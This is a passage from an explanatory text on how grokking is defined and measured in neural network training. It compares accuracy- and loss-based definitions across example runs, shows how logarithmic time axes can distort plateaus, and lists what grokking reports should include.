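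Using a fixed level has other problems. If c is below the final test loss, the run never counts as generalizing, even if its accuracy is perfect. And because t₂ is the first step at which the test loss is low enough, the definition misses runs in which the test loss starts low, rises and then falls again, as in some cases of double descent.

### Four definitions applied to the same runs

Kumar and colleagues' loss definition depends only on the shape of the curves, with no numerical level. The table compares it with the other definitions on four examples from earlier sections. For the linear model, λ is 0.9 and the cut-off on the squared error is 0.001.

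| Run | Accuracy hitting times | Fitted accuracy curves | Loss hitting times | Shape of loss curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear teacher-student model | Yes: 95% at steps 2,400 and 22,900 | Yes: midpoints near steps 640 and 10,600 | Yes: loss of 0.01 at steps 240 and 4,500 | No: test loss falls from the start |
| Addition modulo 23 | Yes: about epoch 2,000, then 3,000–4,000 | Probably: test accuracy rises later | Yes: loss of 0.06 at about epoch 2,000, then 3,000–4,000 | Yes: test loss rises, then falls |
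| Ten blobs, noise level 0.15 | Barely: small delay | Barely: small delay | Probably: test loss falls clearly later | Probably, if the test loss is level at first |
| Two classes, 100 nuisance features per example | No: test accuracy stays near 50% | No: there is no rise to fit | Yes for c = 2, but never for c = 1 | Yes: test loss stays level, then falls |

Only modular addition clearly fits the general pattern under every definition, but its delay is short, and the small test set makes that delay hard to measure precisely. With about 53 test pairs, an accuracy threshold of 98% allows one mistake and a threshold of 99% allows none.

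The blob experiment is a borderline case of grokking in accuracy. *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* describes the delay as small at this noise level, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* would count any positive delay as grokking if it appeared with every seed. Someone who expects a long plateau would not count the same run.

No single column can replace the others, as the linear model and the two-class model show. In the linear model, the student does much worse on new data than on its training data for thousands of steps, and a definition based only on the shape of the loss would miss this gap. In the two-class model, the test loss falls greatly but the answers get no better, and a definition based only on loss would count that as generalization.

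### How a logarithmic axis changes the picture

Many plots of grokking have a logarithmic time axis because the delay can span several orders of magnitude, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. Such an axis can make a late rise look more sudden than it was, as in the division run of Power and colleagues.

The slope of an accuracy curve on a logarithmic axis is

dA/d(ln t) = t dA/dt

so the same rise per step looks steeper later in training. If we use the measures of Miller and colleagues, the steepness of the test curve relative to the training curve becomes (1 + m)R_rel. In the linear model with λ = 0.9, the test curve is a twelfth as steep per step as the training curve. But its midpoint comes almost 17 times later, so on a logarithmic axis it looks about 1.4 times *steeper*.

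A logarithmic axis can even create a plateau. In one run by Xu and colleagues, where the teacher always outputs zero, the test loss shrinks by about 0.002% per step once the student has fitted its training data. It stays above 90% of its starting value for about 5,300 steps and falls to 10% by about step 115,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the first 5,300 steps take up 62% of the width and the fall to 10% takes up 22%, so the curve looks flat and then drops. On a linear axis, the same curve falls fastest at the beginning, with no plateau before the drop. Someone who judges the curve by eye could therefore reach different conclusions on the two axes.

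A logarithmic axis can instead hide a delay late in training. Kumar and colleagues warn that a small gap on the right of one of their plots represents several thousand epochs.

The position of the training curve on this axis depends heavily on how often the researchers check accuracy. Manir and Rupa plot the run described above with times of 1,000 and 33,000 steps, but list 2,000 and 34,000 in a table for the same settings and seed. All the times in that table are multiples of 2,000, which suggests they checked accuracy less often for the table. The delay is 32,000 steps either way, but the ratio between the two times is 33 in the plot and 17 in the table.

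In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as a system grows, so even a curve that is steep on both axes isn't enough to show one. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using the term for grokking only if some measured quantity changes more sharply as the network's width, the data or the computing power increases. That quantity should also be connected to how the network solves the task, since a jump in test accuracy alone may come from the benchmark.

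### What a report of grokking should contain

The failures in these examples suggest what researchers should publish when they report grokking:

- Training and test curves for both loss and accuracy, from the same run. In the two-class model, test loss fell by 99% while accuracy stayed at chance.
- The rule for counting an answer as correct and, for numerical answers, results under several cut-offs. Kumar and colleagues made grokking appear and disappear in a single teacher-student run by changing the cut-off.
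- Hitting times at several levels, using the same quantity for training and test data and a test level that is no stricter than the training level. One run of Gning and Dohmatob's model reaches 95% accuracy late and never reaches 99%, and Amir's delay can vanish with a stricter cut-off on the training loss.
- The accuracy expected from guessing and the loss of a model that ignores its input. Without these, an accuracy of 19.9% can pass for chance, and a student that has only lost its random weights can seem to have generalized.
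- The median and other percentiles of the test loss, as well as the average. A few confident mistakes can keep the average high while the network already gets 95% of its answers right.
- The steepness of the rise, separately from the delay, and plots with both linear and logarithmic time axes. An ordinary exponential decline can look like a plateau and a sudden drop on a logarithmic axis.
- The results for every seed, including runs that never generalized, along with the length of training and how often the researchers checked performance. Leaving out one failed run roughly halved the average delay in Manir and Rupa's example.
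- For runs without weight decay, the numerical precision and the share of training examples with a computed loss of exactly zero. Rounding errors can stop a network from learning, so that it seems unable to generalize.
- Measurements of the model's internal features, if the researchers claim to know when it learned the task. In the Recursive Feature Machine, those features improved for several iterations while test loss and test accuracy were both flat.
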